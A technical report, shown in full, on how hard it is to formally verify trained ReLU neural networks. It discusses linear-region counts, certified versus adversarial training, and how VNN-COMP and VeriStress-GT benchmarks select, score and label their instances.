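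*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) shows that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ of the gradients. For any batch size, SGD can emulate every efficient learner if ρ is small enough. If bρ² grows faster than log n, SGD can do no more than the statistical algorithms described earlier, which learn only through averages. When ρ = 1/n, for example, this happens if b grows faster than n² log n.

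Emulation also doesn't immediately produce networks that are hard to verify, because its accuracy is an average over the data. Suppose the labels come from a 3SAT formula with 100 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment, and the training inputs are uniformly random. A network that always answers "false" has accuracy 1 − 2^(−100), almost the same as a network that computes the formula exactly. But if the property to verify is that the network never answers "true", only the always-"false" network satisfies it. Abbe and Sandon's theorem doesn't determine which of the two training produces. It also covers only inputs made of bits, while a verification box contains every real value in between.

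### Why a low average loss does not bound the maximum

The same gap between an average and a maximum appears in very small networks. Take a single neuron with d inputs between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ + … + x_d − (d − 1)).

On the box [0, 1]^d, the ReLU neuron max(0, x₁ + … + x_d − (d − 1)) outputs 1 when every input is 1, and outputs 0 unless the inputs add up to more than d − 1, which happens on a fraction 1/d! of the box. If the correct output is always 0, the neuron's largest error is 1, but its mean squared error over the box is only 2/(d + 2)!. For d = 10, that is about 4 × 10^(−9), and the chance that any of 60,000 uniformly random training examples activates the neuron is below 2%. If none does, the neuron never receives a gradient and training leaves the violation in place. This does not require extreme weights, since the neuron's input weights are all 1.

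A limit on how fast the output can change helps bound the maximum error. Suppose the output changes by at most L times the largest change in any coordinate. An error of 1 at some point then implies an error of at least ½ at every point within 1/(2L) of it. If 1/(2L) is less than 1, these points fill at least a fraction (1/(2L))^d of the d-dimensional unit box. A mean squared error below ¼ · (1/(2L))^d therefore rules out an error of 1. For 784 inputs and L = 1, this threshold is about 10^(−237).

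The bound is more useful for a small box. If the radius is below 1/(4L), the output can't change by more than ½ across the box, so one evaluation is nearly enough to decide the instance. Robustness certificates based on Lipschitz constants rely on this, but they need L to be small enough for the radius, which a low training loss doesn't ensure.

### Counting linear regions

One argument that trained ReLU networks are easier to verify than the worst case is that they divide their input space into far fewer regions than they could. The network is linear on each region, so a verifier can in principle check the regions one by one.

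In the worst case, a network can have very many linear regions. Telgarsky constructs a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 neurons, so a network with one input variable and 64 neurons can produce about a million teeth. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases removes most of these teeth. It also proves that, for randomly initialized networks, the average number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of neurons, whatever the depth.

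They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 20 passes over the data, reaching 95% to 98% test accuracy. Along lines through the origin and a training image, the number of regions started close to the number of neurons and stayed within a small constant factor of it throughout training, falling slightly and then rising again.

*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) bounds the average number of regions per unit volume of a higher-dimensional input space. For N neurons and d inputs, the bound is (TN)^d/d! when N is at least d, and 2^N otherwise. The constant T depends on how large the neurons' gradients get and how concentrated their biases are, but not directly on depth. A network with three layers of 32 neurons should have about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions in a plane, and its count was near that value before training. Training it to memorise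 random labels for random points raised the count by only a small constant factor.

This suggests that verification takes expected polynomial time when the number of inputs d is fixed and T stays bounded as networks grow, though Hanin and Rolnick do not draw this conclusion. Under these conditions, the average number of regions is polynomial in N. An algorithm can list the regions by adding neurons one at a time, using linear programs to find which existing regions each new neuron cuts, and then solve one more linear program per region to look for a violation. Expected polynomial time is stronger than Levin's condition requires. A full proof would also have to handle rounding, because the bound assumes continuous weights.

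Verification is NP-hard in the worst case even for networks with one input and four neurons per layer. This is compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's result for randomly initialized networks, because they can bound the gradients only when depth is small compared with width, and the networks in the hardness result stay narrow as they grow deeper.

The theorem allows weights that depend on one another, so it could apply to trained networks. But it requires bounded gradients at every input, and a bounded probability density for each bias even when all the other parameters are known. Hanin and Rolnick say there is no a priori reason for these bounds to hold after training. Their experiments on small networks suggest that the bounds roughly hold.

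### Few regions can still mean many unstable neurons

For images, the bound is too large to help much. With 784 inputs and 96 neurons, N is below d and the bound is 2^96, the total number of on/off patterns. With 10,000 neurons and T = 1, it is about 10^1205, which is far below 2^10,000 but still more patterns than any verifier could check. The theorem also holds only for cubes above a certain size, so it doesn't apply directly to the small boxes used in robustness queries.

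Hanin and Rolnick also measured the average distance from a sample point to the nearest region boundary, which is more relevant to verification. It stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. This distance is Euclidean, and the corners of a box of radius ε are much further than ε from its centre. For a neuron with 784 inputs and Gaussian-like weights, the box crosses the neuron's boundary if that boundary lies within about 22ε of the centre, or 0.22 at ε = 0.01.

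If boundaries are equally dense out to that distance, the box crosses between about 0.15N and 0.56N of them. A network with three layers of 64 neurons would then have roughly 30 to 110 unstable neurons, and a verifier that tried every combination would have to check between 10⁹ and 10³³ cases. The estimate is rough, but its upper end is close to the 51% calculated earlier for Gaussian weights. The number of unstable neurons grows in proportion to the size of the network, even though the number of regions along a line is small.

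### Later work on regions and simplicity

The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists later work that extends the counts, with similar bounds for maxout networks (whose neurons take the maximum of several linear functions) and an application to data that lie on a curved surface within the input space.

The region counts that Hanin and Rolnick found to be stable over 20 epochs may not stay stable with longer training. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) describes experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of regions near the data drops sharply late in training, after the training loss is already near zero, while robustness to attacks rises. Patel and Montúfar reproduced this with a four-layer network of 200 neurons per layer, using 1,000 MNIST images and starting weights twice the standard size.

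To explain the drop, Patel and Montúfar define local complexity, the average density of region boundaries around the data when the biases receive a little random noise. It is approximately the sum, over all neurons, of the length of the neuron's gradient times the probability density of its switching exactly at the data point, so neurons with small gradients or distant boundaries contribute little. They relate low local complexity to small weights and low-dimensional representations. Under an assumption about how the weights grow late in training, they bound local complexity by roughly log(1/λ), where λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They leave open a detailed analysis of how training changes local complexity.

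These results support the idea that gradient descent is biased towards simple functions, but simplicity near the data is again measured as an average. Patel and Montúfar measure it partly by total variation, the average length of the output's gradient over the data. For a network with one input, they prove that a small enough total variation rules out violations near a point that the network classifies with a margin. In one dimension the output must pass through every value between the margin and zero to reach a violation, which adds a certain amount to the total variation. With many inputs, a violation can lie in a corner where hardly any data falls. The ten-input neuron above has an average gradient length of about 10^(−6) over its box, yet its output still reaches 1.

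### How the training objective changes the work

The training objective can matter more for a verifier than any general bias of gradient descent. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average, over examples, of the largest loss in a box around each one. Finding that largest loss exactly is a hard verification problem, so an attack approximates it. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input in small steps to increase the loss and moves it back into the box whenever it leaves. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), with M attack steps, each batch takes about M + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training. The attack may miss the worst input, so a low adversarial loss doesn't prove that the true maximum is low.

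Certified training minimises an upper bound on the largest loss instead. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a range for each neuron's value, layer by layer, which takes little more work than two ordinary evaluations of the network. In the two-neuron example from the start of the report, A lies between 0 and 2 and B between 0 and 1, so IBP gives an upper bound of 1 on y = −A + B. This is looser than the bound of 2/3 from linear relaxation, and neither bound proves the property y ≤ 0.4.

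Certified training would change the weights. If it lowers B's bias from 0 to −1, B's input never exceeds 0 and B is always off. The interval bound on y falls to 0, which proves the property without any splitting. The true maximum of y in the original network was already 0, so an attack would have found no violation, and adversarial training would have been unlikely to make this change. However, B no longer helps the network distinguish inputs after the change.

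ReLU-stability regularization penalizes unstable neurons directly. A neuron with input bounds l and u is unstable exactly when l·u is negative. A common penalty is −tanh(1 + l·u), which is close to 1 for a clearly unstable neuron and close to −1 for a clearly stable one. Lowering B's bias to −1 reduces its penalty from 0.76 to −0.76. Making 20 unstable neurons stable reduces the worst-case number of cases by a factor of about a million.

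### What measurements show for each kind of training

Adversarial training can make verification much slower, as Bosman and colleagues showed by counting timeouts on MNIST networks. A plausible reason is that an adversarially trained network may still be safe at a radius where a search quickly finds violations in an ordinary network. The verifier must then prove safety over a larger box, where more neurons are unstable.

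Data from König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, show why a high success rate can mean different things. König collected 79 image classifiers from earlier verification papers and tested 100 images on each. The MNIST networks include ones with ordinary, adversarial and certified training. At radius 0.012, three verifiers running on graphics processors gave these results on the ReLU networks without pooling layers:

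| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Solved by at least one verifier | 2,308 | 2,364 |
| Of these, safe | 2,180 | 102 |
| Of these, unsafe | 128 | 2,262 |
| Solved by all three verifiers | 948 | 1,048 |
| Of these, safe | 895 | 0 |

The success rates are 92% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, but most of the MNIST answers are proofs and almost all the CIFAR-10 answers are violations. A verifier that is good at finding violations would have a high success rate on the CIFAR-10 networks even if it could prove almost nothing. The collection also mixes training methods, so we can't tell from these totals which method made the instances easy.

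More recent tests show that interval bounds can be very loose on networks that weren't trained for them. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* ran five verifiers on 90 queries about fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of six minutes per query on a 32-core processor. Each solved between 35 and 47. On the last 16 queries, the gap between the interval lower bound on the classification margin and the smallest margin found by sampling was at least 200,000 times that smallest margin. Interval bounds are too loose to prove robustness for networks like these, but certified training can produce networks for which they are tight enough.

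The same experiments measured how many inputs influence the margin, using the average of ‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂², where g is the margin's gradient. This value is 1 if only one input matters and r if r inputs matter equally. When it was small, the fraction of unstable neurons had little effect on how often verifiers timed out. Seven queries on convolutional networks were each solved by at most two verifiers, and all seven had values above 1,000, more than twice any value for the MNIST networks. Part of this difference may reflect image size, since a gradient with Gaussian entries would have a value of about 500 for MNIST's 784 inputs and about 1,960 for CIFAR-10's 3,072.

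*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (August 2026) examined how often a verifier could reuse a proof from one query for another, which works best if the same neurons are stable in both. It compared six training methods: ordinary training, PGD, and four that aim at certification or combine it with attacks. For each dataset, it used one network per method, all with seven layers of 200 neurons.

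The training method strongly affected how many neurons were stable, but even networks with certified training varied widely between layers and datasets. In most cases, the share of first-layer neurons that stayed stable across a group of queries fell quickly as the group grew. Different images make different neurons unstable, so a verifier can't assume that a fixed set of neurons is stable for the whole dataset.

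Some published comparisons are less reliable. In *Veriphi*, Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026) report that a verifier proved a CIFAR-10 network robust on 80% of test images at radius 0.004 after adversarial training, but on only 10% after IBP training and 13% after ordinary training. But they trained the adversarial network at radius 8/255 and the IBP network at 2/255, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Their MNIST results also can't be right as they stand. For one IBP network, the verified share rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at 0.08, although the share of robust images can't rise as the radius grows. They drew 512 new test images for each radius, but sampling error explains only about four percentage points of that rise.

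### From verifiable networks to trained networks

Certified training uses the verifier's own bound as its objective, which shifts the distribution toward networks on which that bound works. Verifiers' success on these networks is therefore not a good reason to expect trained networks in general to be easy to verify.

Levin's domination condition makes the objection precise. An algorithm that works under certified training also works under ordinary training if certified training produces each network at most polynomially less often than ordinary training does. Nobody has shown anything like this, and the interval gaps above suggest that the two methods produce very different networks.

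Even certified training produces some networks that are hard to verify. Pure interval training tends to reduce accuracy, so newer methods relax it. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted sum of an adversarial loss and an interval loss. More weight on the adversarial loss usually improves accuracy but makes the network harder to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 includes a benchmark of such networks, and Ladner and colleagues report that complete verification of them takes a lot of computation.

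Certified training is still useful to someone who controls the training. For a fixed network, a certifier can check the boxes around 10,000 test images that were not used in training. With 95% confidence, the share it proves safe is within about 1.4 percentage points of the share it would prove safe for new images from the same source. This is an average-case statement about one network and one distribution of boxes.

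The current way of measuring verified accuracy also fits the theory. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* first runs a strong attack on each correctly classified image and, if the attack fails, tries a series of increasingly powerful verifiers. Some images remain unresolved. If the attack fails on 85% of all images and the verifiers prove 80% of all images safe, the procedure returns "don't know" on the remaining 5%. This 5% is its failure rate as an errorless heuristic, whereas verified accuracy alone also counts misclassified and unsafe images as failures.

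### A conjecture that experiments could test

A claim that trained networks are easy to verify requires a family of instances of increasing size. The following made-up example is simple enough to analyse and takes little compute to run.

| Part of the definition | Choice |
|---|---|
| Data model | The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each of the d inputs is Gaussian with mean y/2 and standard deviation 1 |
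| Architecture | Two hidden layers of d ReLU neurons, with the sign of one output as the class |
| Training | Gaussian starting weights with a new seed for each network, then one SGD step on each of d² new examples, with logistic loss and learning rate 1/d |
| Precision | 16 binary digits after the point |
| Centre | A new input that the network classifies correctly |
| Radius | 0.1 in every coordinate |
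| Property | The output keeps its sign over the whole box |

The data don't guarantee that violations exist. At d = 100, the sum of the inputs for a positive example is about 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The worst perturbation lowers the sum by 10, so a classifier that takes the sign of the sum misclassifies some point in the box for only about 3 examples in 100,000. Trying every on/off pattern is infeasible because, before training, about half of the first-layer neurons are unstable at d = 100 and more than 99% at d = 1,600.

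The conjecture is that a specified verifier, such as a gradient attack followed by branch-and-bound with a fixed splitting rule, is an errorless heuristic scheme for this family. Naming the verifier makes the conjecture testable, because the failure of one verifier couldn't refute the weaker claim that some efficient algorithm exists.

To test the conjecture, we could train 1,000 networks at each of several sizes and find the time limit within which the verifier solves 99% of the instances. As the number of inputs d grows from 100 to 800, this limit rises by a factor of 512 if it grows like d³, and by a factor of about 3 × 10^10 if it doubles with every 20 additional inputs. In the second case, the verifier would become too slow to run long before d = 800. A scheme must also solve 99.9% of the instances in time that is only polynomially longer, and testing this separately takes at least 10,000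 networks per size.

The results should list safe and unsafe instances separately. If the attack finds violations in nearly every box after training, the conjecture would be true, but it would show nothing about how hard it is to prove safety. Repeating the experiment with adversarial or IBP training at radius 0.1 would show how much of the difficulty depends on the training objective.

Measurements can't show that every efficient verifier fails. Proving that would require a planted distribution for this family, in which networks with a hidden violation look like ordinary outputs of the training procedure above, even in their rounded weights.

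## What verification benchmarks sample

Much of the evidence about ordinary instances comes from the benchmarks of VNN-COMP, an annual competition that has run since 2020. In the 2025 edition, seven tools ran on 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Picking one of these benchmarks at random and then one of its instances defines a probability distribution, though nobody designed it as one.

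### How VNN-COMP chooses its instances

Between April and June 2025, researchers and companies proposed benchmarks, each a set of related instances. Twelve of the 25 benchmarks came from groups that also entered a tool. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the eventual winner, proposed or co-proposed seven. Other proposers included Collins Aerospace and a group that works on power grids.

The tool teams then voted on the benchmarks. The 16 with votes from at least half of the teams formed the regular track, and the other nine, which had at least one vote each, formed the extended track. A team gains little by voting for a benchmark its tool can't load, so the vote probably favours common network types. Vision transformers and object detectors ended up in the extended track.

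The proposer of a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and these limits can total at most six hours, so more instances mean shorter limits. safeNLP, a benchmark of text classifiers, has 1,080 instances at 20 seconds each, which is exactly six hours. ACAS Xu, a benchmark of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, has 186 instances at 116 seconds each, or 5.99 hours.

A correct answer earns ten points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout earns nothing. The organizers divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points, so all benchmarks count equally. The 12 instances of cersyve, which concern safety certificates for controllers, count as much as safeNLP's 1,080. The weighting can matter. NNV, for example, solved 41% of the 2,699 instances in the regular track, but its average over the 16 benchmarks was 49%.

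For most instances, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. If tools disagree, the organizers accept "unsafe" only if the tool supplies an input and they confirm, by running the network on it, that it violates the property.

### Solved fractions in 2025

| Benchmark | Instances | Safe / unsafe according to α,β-CROWN | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 / 47 | 100% | 99.5% |
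| safeNLP (text classifiers) | 1,080 | 433 / 647 | 100% | 90.6% |
| NN4Sys (networks inside databases and video streaming) | 194 | 194 / 0 | 100% | 20.6% |
| CORA (image classifiers, three training methods) | 180 | 22 / 131 | 85% | 82.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (larger image classifiers) | 200 | 100 / 29 | 64.5% | 43% |
| Vision transformers (extended track) | 200 | 125 / 0 | 62.5% | 41.5% |

α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 12 of the 16 regular benchmarks, and 95% of all instances in that track. Network size explains little of the variation. In the extended track it solved all 18 instances of VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 62.5% of those on vision transformers with fewer than 80,000. The VGGNet-16 perturbations range from a single pixel to the whole image, and a box that varies one pixel is easy to handle in a network of any size.

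The mix of safe and violated instances varies just as much. On the CORA benchmark, 86% of the instances that α,β-CROWN solved were violated, while on NN4Sys every instance was safe. As in König's collection, the overall success rate depends on this mix, which the benchmark proposers set.

### How the selection rules bias an estimate of hardness

Benchmark proposers usually cut networks down to a size that verifiers can nearly handle. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the vision transformers have only two or three layers, the proposers of an object-detection benchmark replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one, and the CIFAR-100 benchmark keeps two of the four networks it had in 2022. There is little reason to propose a full-size network on which every tool times out, because it would not distinguish between the tools.

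Filtering removes easy instances. The CIFAR-100 proposers dropped every image that a fast certifier could prove safe. If that filter removed half of the images, which is a guess, α,β-CROWN's success rate on unfiltered images would be about 82% instead of 64.5%. Together, the two kinds of selection concentrate instances near the limit of current tools. Solved fractions could stay roughly constant for years while tools improve, because proposers would keep choosing harder instances.

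A time limit shows what share of instances takes longer, but not how much longer. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN left 35.5% of instances unsolved after 100 seconds. A limit of 10,000 seconds would leave 0.36% unsolved if the unsolved share falls in proportion to 1/T as the limit T grows, but 18% if it falls in proportion to 1/log T. Both curves fit the one measured point, but Levin's condition allows the first kind of decline and not the second.

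Instances just beyond the time limit may also be rare. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* includes an experiment on 15 instances whose networks use powers of degree 18 to 22 in place of ReLU. α,β-CROWN proved nine of them safe in an average of about nine seconds. It hadn't finished the other six after 300 seconds, and they might have needed only slightly longer or far longer.

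### Instances without a known answer

*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* reports that VNN-COMP treats an instance as safe if no tool finds a valid violation, even if some tools time out. Tools that time out still get no points, but the rule affects anyone who uses the results as labels. Since unresolved instances are the hardest, counting them as safe makes safe instances look harder than they are and hides violations that are hard to find.

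The SoundnessBench benchmark shows how large this error can be. The α,β-CROWN team built its 50 instances to be unsafe and tried to hide the violations from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN found a violation in all 50, NeuralSAT in 30 and CORA in none. Without α,β-CROWN, 20 of the unsafe instances would have had no known violation.

NeuralSAT also returned "safe" on 12 of these instances and CORA on 18, and both earned points for those answers. The official ranking counted a violating input against other tools only if it violated the property, with no tolerance, when the organizers reran it. Rounding differs between machines, so some inputs fail this test by a tiny amount. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, CORA's points on SoundnessBench fell from 180 to −2,700.

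The same problem affects benchmarks with unknown answers. On CIFAR-100, under the strict rule, NNV earned points for answering "safe" on 190 of the 200 instances, and α,β-CROWN earned points for reporting violations on 29. At least 19 instances therefore counted as both safe and unsafe. On safeNLP, the tolerance turned 382 of SobolBox's correct "safe" answers into errors. SobolBox samples inputs and answers "safe" if it finds no violation, which is unsound according to its own description.

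The next VNN-COMP is scheduled for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). Its organizers replaced the strict rule with the one described earlier, which still leaves the true answer undecided.

### Hardness depends on the verifier

König's collection of 79 image classifiers, described in the section on training, avoids some of these selection effects, and König ran the verifiers without asking their developers to adapt them. No verifier was best on all instances. Of the MNIST instances given to three verifiers, 8% are hard if "hard" means that every verifier fails, and 62% are hard if it means that at least one fails.

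The relative difficulty of individual instances can also depend on the verifier. On two of the ACAS Xu queries in Kaulen and colleagues' results, α,β-CROWN took 8.35 seconds each, and PyRAT took 56.6 and 58.4 seconds. But nnenum took 2.3 seconds on one and 62.3 on the other. A single slow run may be an accident, but a researcher who had only nnenum would have called the second query 27 times as hard as the first.

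Average-case complexity avoids this ambiguity because it is defined in terms of the best algorithm. Running k verifiers in parallel and stopping at the first answer uses at most k times as much compute as the fastest one on each instance. The compute this combination uses is therefore an upper bound on the difficulty of the distribution, and adding a verifier lowers that bound or leaves it almost unchanged. A later tool may quickly solve an instance that no current tool can.

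Competition results also depend on tuning. Teams choose their tools' settings before they see the final test instances, but they already know the benchmarks. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different sequence of methods for each benchmark. The tools therefore probably solve a larger fraction of instances than they would on unfamiliar networks with default settings.

### Formulas embedded in networks

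Some benchmarks have known answers because a program generates each instance from a problem whose answer is known. SAT-ReLU, the collection of random 3SAT networks mentioned earlier, is by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester. It encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable. Each network has one hidden layer, with one neuron per clause and two per variable. The variable neurons detect inputs that aren't 0 or 1.

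The generator produces equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas, so it doesn't sample random formulas in their natural proportions. Large random formulas become unsatisfiable at about 4.27 clauses per variable. If the number of clauses per variable were drawn uniformly between 1 and 5, only about 18% of large formulas would be unsatisfiable.

α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 instances. PyRAT found all 50 violations but proved only nine of the 50 safe instances, and nnenum found 35 violations and proved nine. For these two tools, proving safety was much harder than finding a violation, as the planted-distribution argument would suggest. But the results of the three best tools are no evidence against the hardness of random 3SAT, because a formula with 100 variables is small for any modern SAT solver.

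### Making an existing instance harder

ReluSplitter, the rewriting tool mentioned earlier, is by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen. The identity

ReLU(z) = ReLU(2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z))

shows how a rewriting can add unstable neurons without changing the answer. It holds for every z, because ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) always equals z − 2. Suppose z lies between 1 and 3 on the allowed inputs. The original neuron is always on, so a verifier handles it exactly. After the rewriting, z − 2 and 2 − z both range from −1 to 1, so both new inner neurons are unstable. At z = 2 the true value is 2, but the usual linear bounds allow anything from 1.5 to 2.5.

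The ReluSplitter benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 had 220 instances, made by rewriting instances from four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of them and PyRAT solved 35%, even with three times the usual time limit. Part of the difficulty comes from how the network is written, and a verifier might be able to remove some of it. The two inner neurons in the example above have exactly opposite weights, so a program could search for such pairs and merge them before verification starts.

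### VeriStress-GT

ReluSplitter copies its labels from the original instance, so it needs an instance with a known answer. VeriStress-GT, which *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* introduced in May 2026, builds networks from scratch along with a proof that they are safe. It has nine constructions, and the published test set contains 225 instances.

One construction uses the paired neurons mentioned in the section on training. A small version has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between −0.5 and 0.5, and two pairs of neurons:

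- ReLU(0.1 + x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(0.1 − x₁ − x₂)
- ReLU(0.1 + x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(0.1 − x₁ + x₂)

In each pair, the two values before the ReLU add up to 0.2, so they can't both be below 0.1, and the larger output is at least 0.1. The network's score for the correct class is the smaller of these two larger outputs, which equals 0.1 + ||x₁| − |x₂||. All other classes score 0, so the correct class always scores at least 0.1 higher and the instance is safe.

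The network computes the larger and smaller values with three more ReLU neurons, using max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). Interval bounds treat neurons separately and lose the connection within each pair. Each of the first four neurons has an input between −0.9 and 1.1, so the intervals allow all four to output 0 at once. Propagating the intervals through the last three neurons gives a lower bound of −2.2 on the score, although the true minimum is 0.1. The test instances have 100 inputs and up to 128 pairs.

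The Difficulty Profile describes an instance by five numbers that don't depend on any verifier. For this small network they are easy to calculate:

| Component | What it measures | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum margin | Smallest lead of the correct class at sampled inputs | About 0.1 |
| Relative interval gap | Distance from that margin down to the interval bound, divided by the margin | About 23 |
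| Unstable fraction | Share of neurons that the intervals can't show to be always on or always off | 7 of 7 |
| Local-region complexity | Logarithm of the number of different gradients at sampled inputs, after rounding | ln 4, or 1.39 |
| Effective gradient dimension | Roughly how many inputs influence the margin | 2 |

The components can vary independently. Another construction uses a convex function, as the maximum-cut network does, to place the worst input at a corner of the box. Its sampled gradients were identical after rounding, so its local-region complexity was 0, but verifiers slowed down or timed out as the interval gap grew. Loose bounds, rather than a large number of linear regions, seem to make these instances hard. The five numbers don't fully predict running time, and the paper doesn't claim they do.

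### Results and bugs

Five verifiers ran on the 225 instances with a limit of ten minutes each. Every instance was supposed to be safe.

| Verifier | Proved safe | Wrongly answered "unsafe" | Timeout or "don't know" | Error or unsupported network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
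| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The nnenum total is uncertain, because the paper's counts for the separate constructions add up to 105. The last column measures software support, not hardness. Without it, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NeuralSAT each proved between 86% and 88% of the instances they could process, although these weren't the same instances.

The best tool differed between constructions. One construction computes the exact critical radius of a small network with a mixed-integer program, then sets the box slightly smaller than that radius. NeuralSAT solved 27 of these 31 instances, nnenum solved 24, and the other three tools solved 19 each. On 30 older benchmark instances with convolutional networks, Marabou solved the most, with 20, while α,β-CROWN solved 15.

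Many of the wrong answers came from numerical tolerances. At a radius of 0.999 times the exact critical radius, several verifiers reported violations that don't exist. A more serious bug appeared in a separate test with boxes slightly larger than the critical radius, where at least one other class can beat the correct one. One widely used verifier, which the paper doesn't name, checked the other classes in turn but seemed to return only the result for the last one, so it answered "safe" when an earlier class could win but the last could not. The developers have since fixed the bug.

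The labels aren't equally reliable. The paired-neuron proof takes a few lines of algebra, but the exact-radius labels rely on a mixed-integer solver, which has rounding errors. For the 22 networks with polynomial activations, a program searched each box from 50 random starting points for a point on the decision boundary and kept the instance if it found none, which suggests the instance is safe but doesn't prove it.

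All 225 instances are safe, so a program that always prints "safe" would get every label right. The set tests how well verifiers prove safety, but detecting false "safe" results, the errors that matter most to users, also requires unsafe instances.

### What a collection can and cannot show

Benchmarks are useful even without a probability distribution over instances. A generated instance that a verifier fails to solve proves that hard instances exist for that verifier. If the correct answer is known, evaluators can count wrong answers as well as timeouts. They can also compare several verifiers fairly on the same instances by using the same hardware and time limit.

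Estimating a rate requires random sampling from a defined population. The CIFAR-100 benchmark's 200 images are a random sample of the images that passed the filter for two networks, so α,β-CROWN's success rate of 64.5% has a sampling error of about 7 percentage points at 95% confidence. That error applies only to those two networks, that filter and a limit of 100 seconds. The rate's error as an estimate for trained networks in general is unknown, because the two networks weren't chosen at random. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't fix this unless they were chosen by a stated rule.

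VeriStress-GT can't provide such a rate either, because it uses constructions and parameter ranges chosen to stress verifiers, and most of its networks are designed rather than trained. The 86% that α,β-CROWN proved safe would change if the test set contained fewer than 50 of the convolutional networks that every verifier solved.

The VNN-COMP benchmark of two-input networks with random thresholds comes close to measuring how solving time grows with network size. Its generator supplies 30 random networks at each of eight sizes. Because of the six-hour cap, the 2025 competition used only 32 of these 240 instances. Five tools solved all 32, but that is too few instances to tell polynomial from exponential growth.
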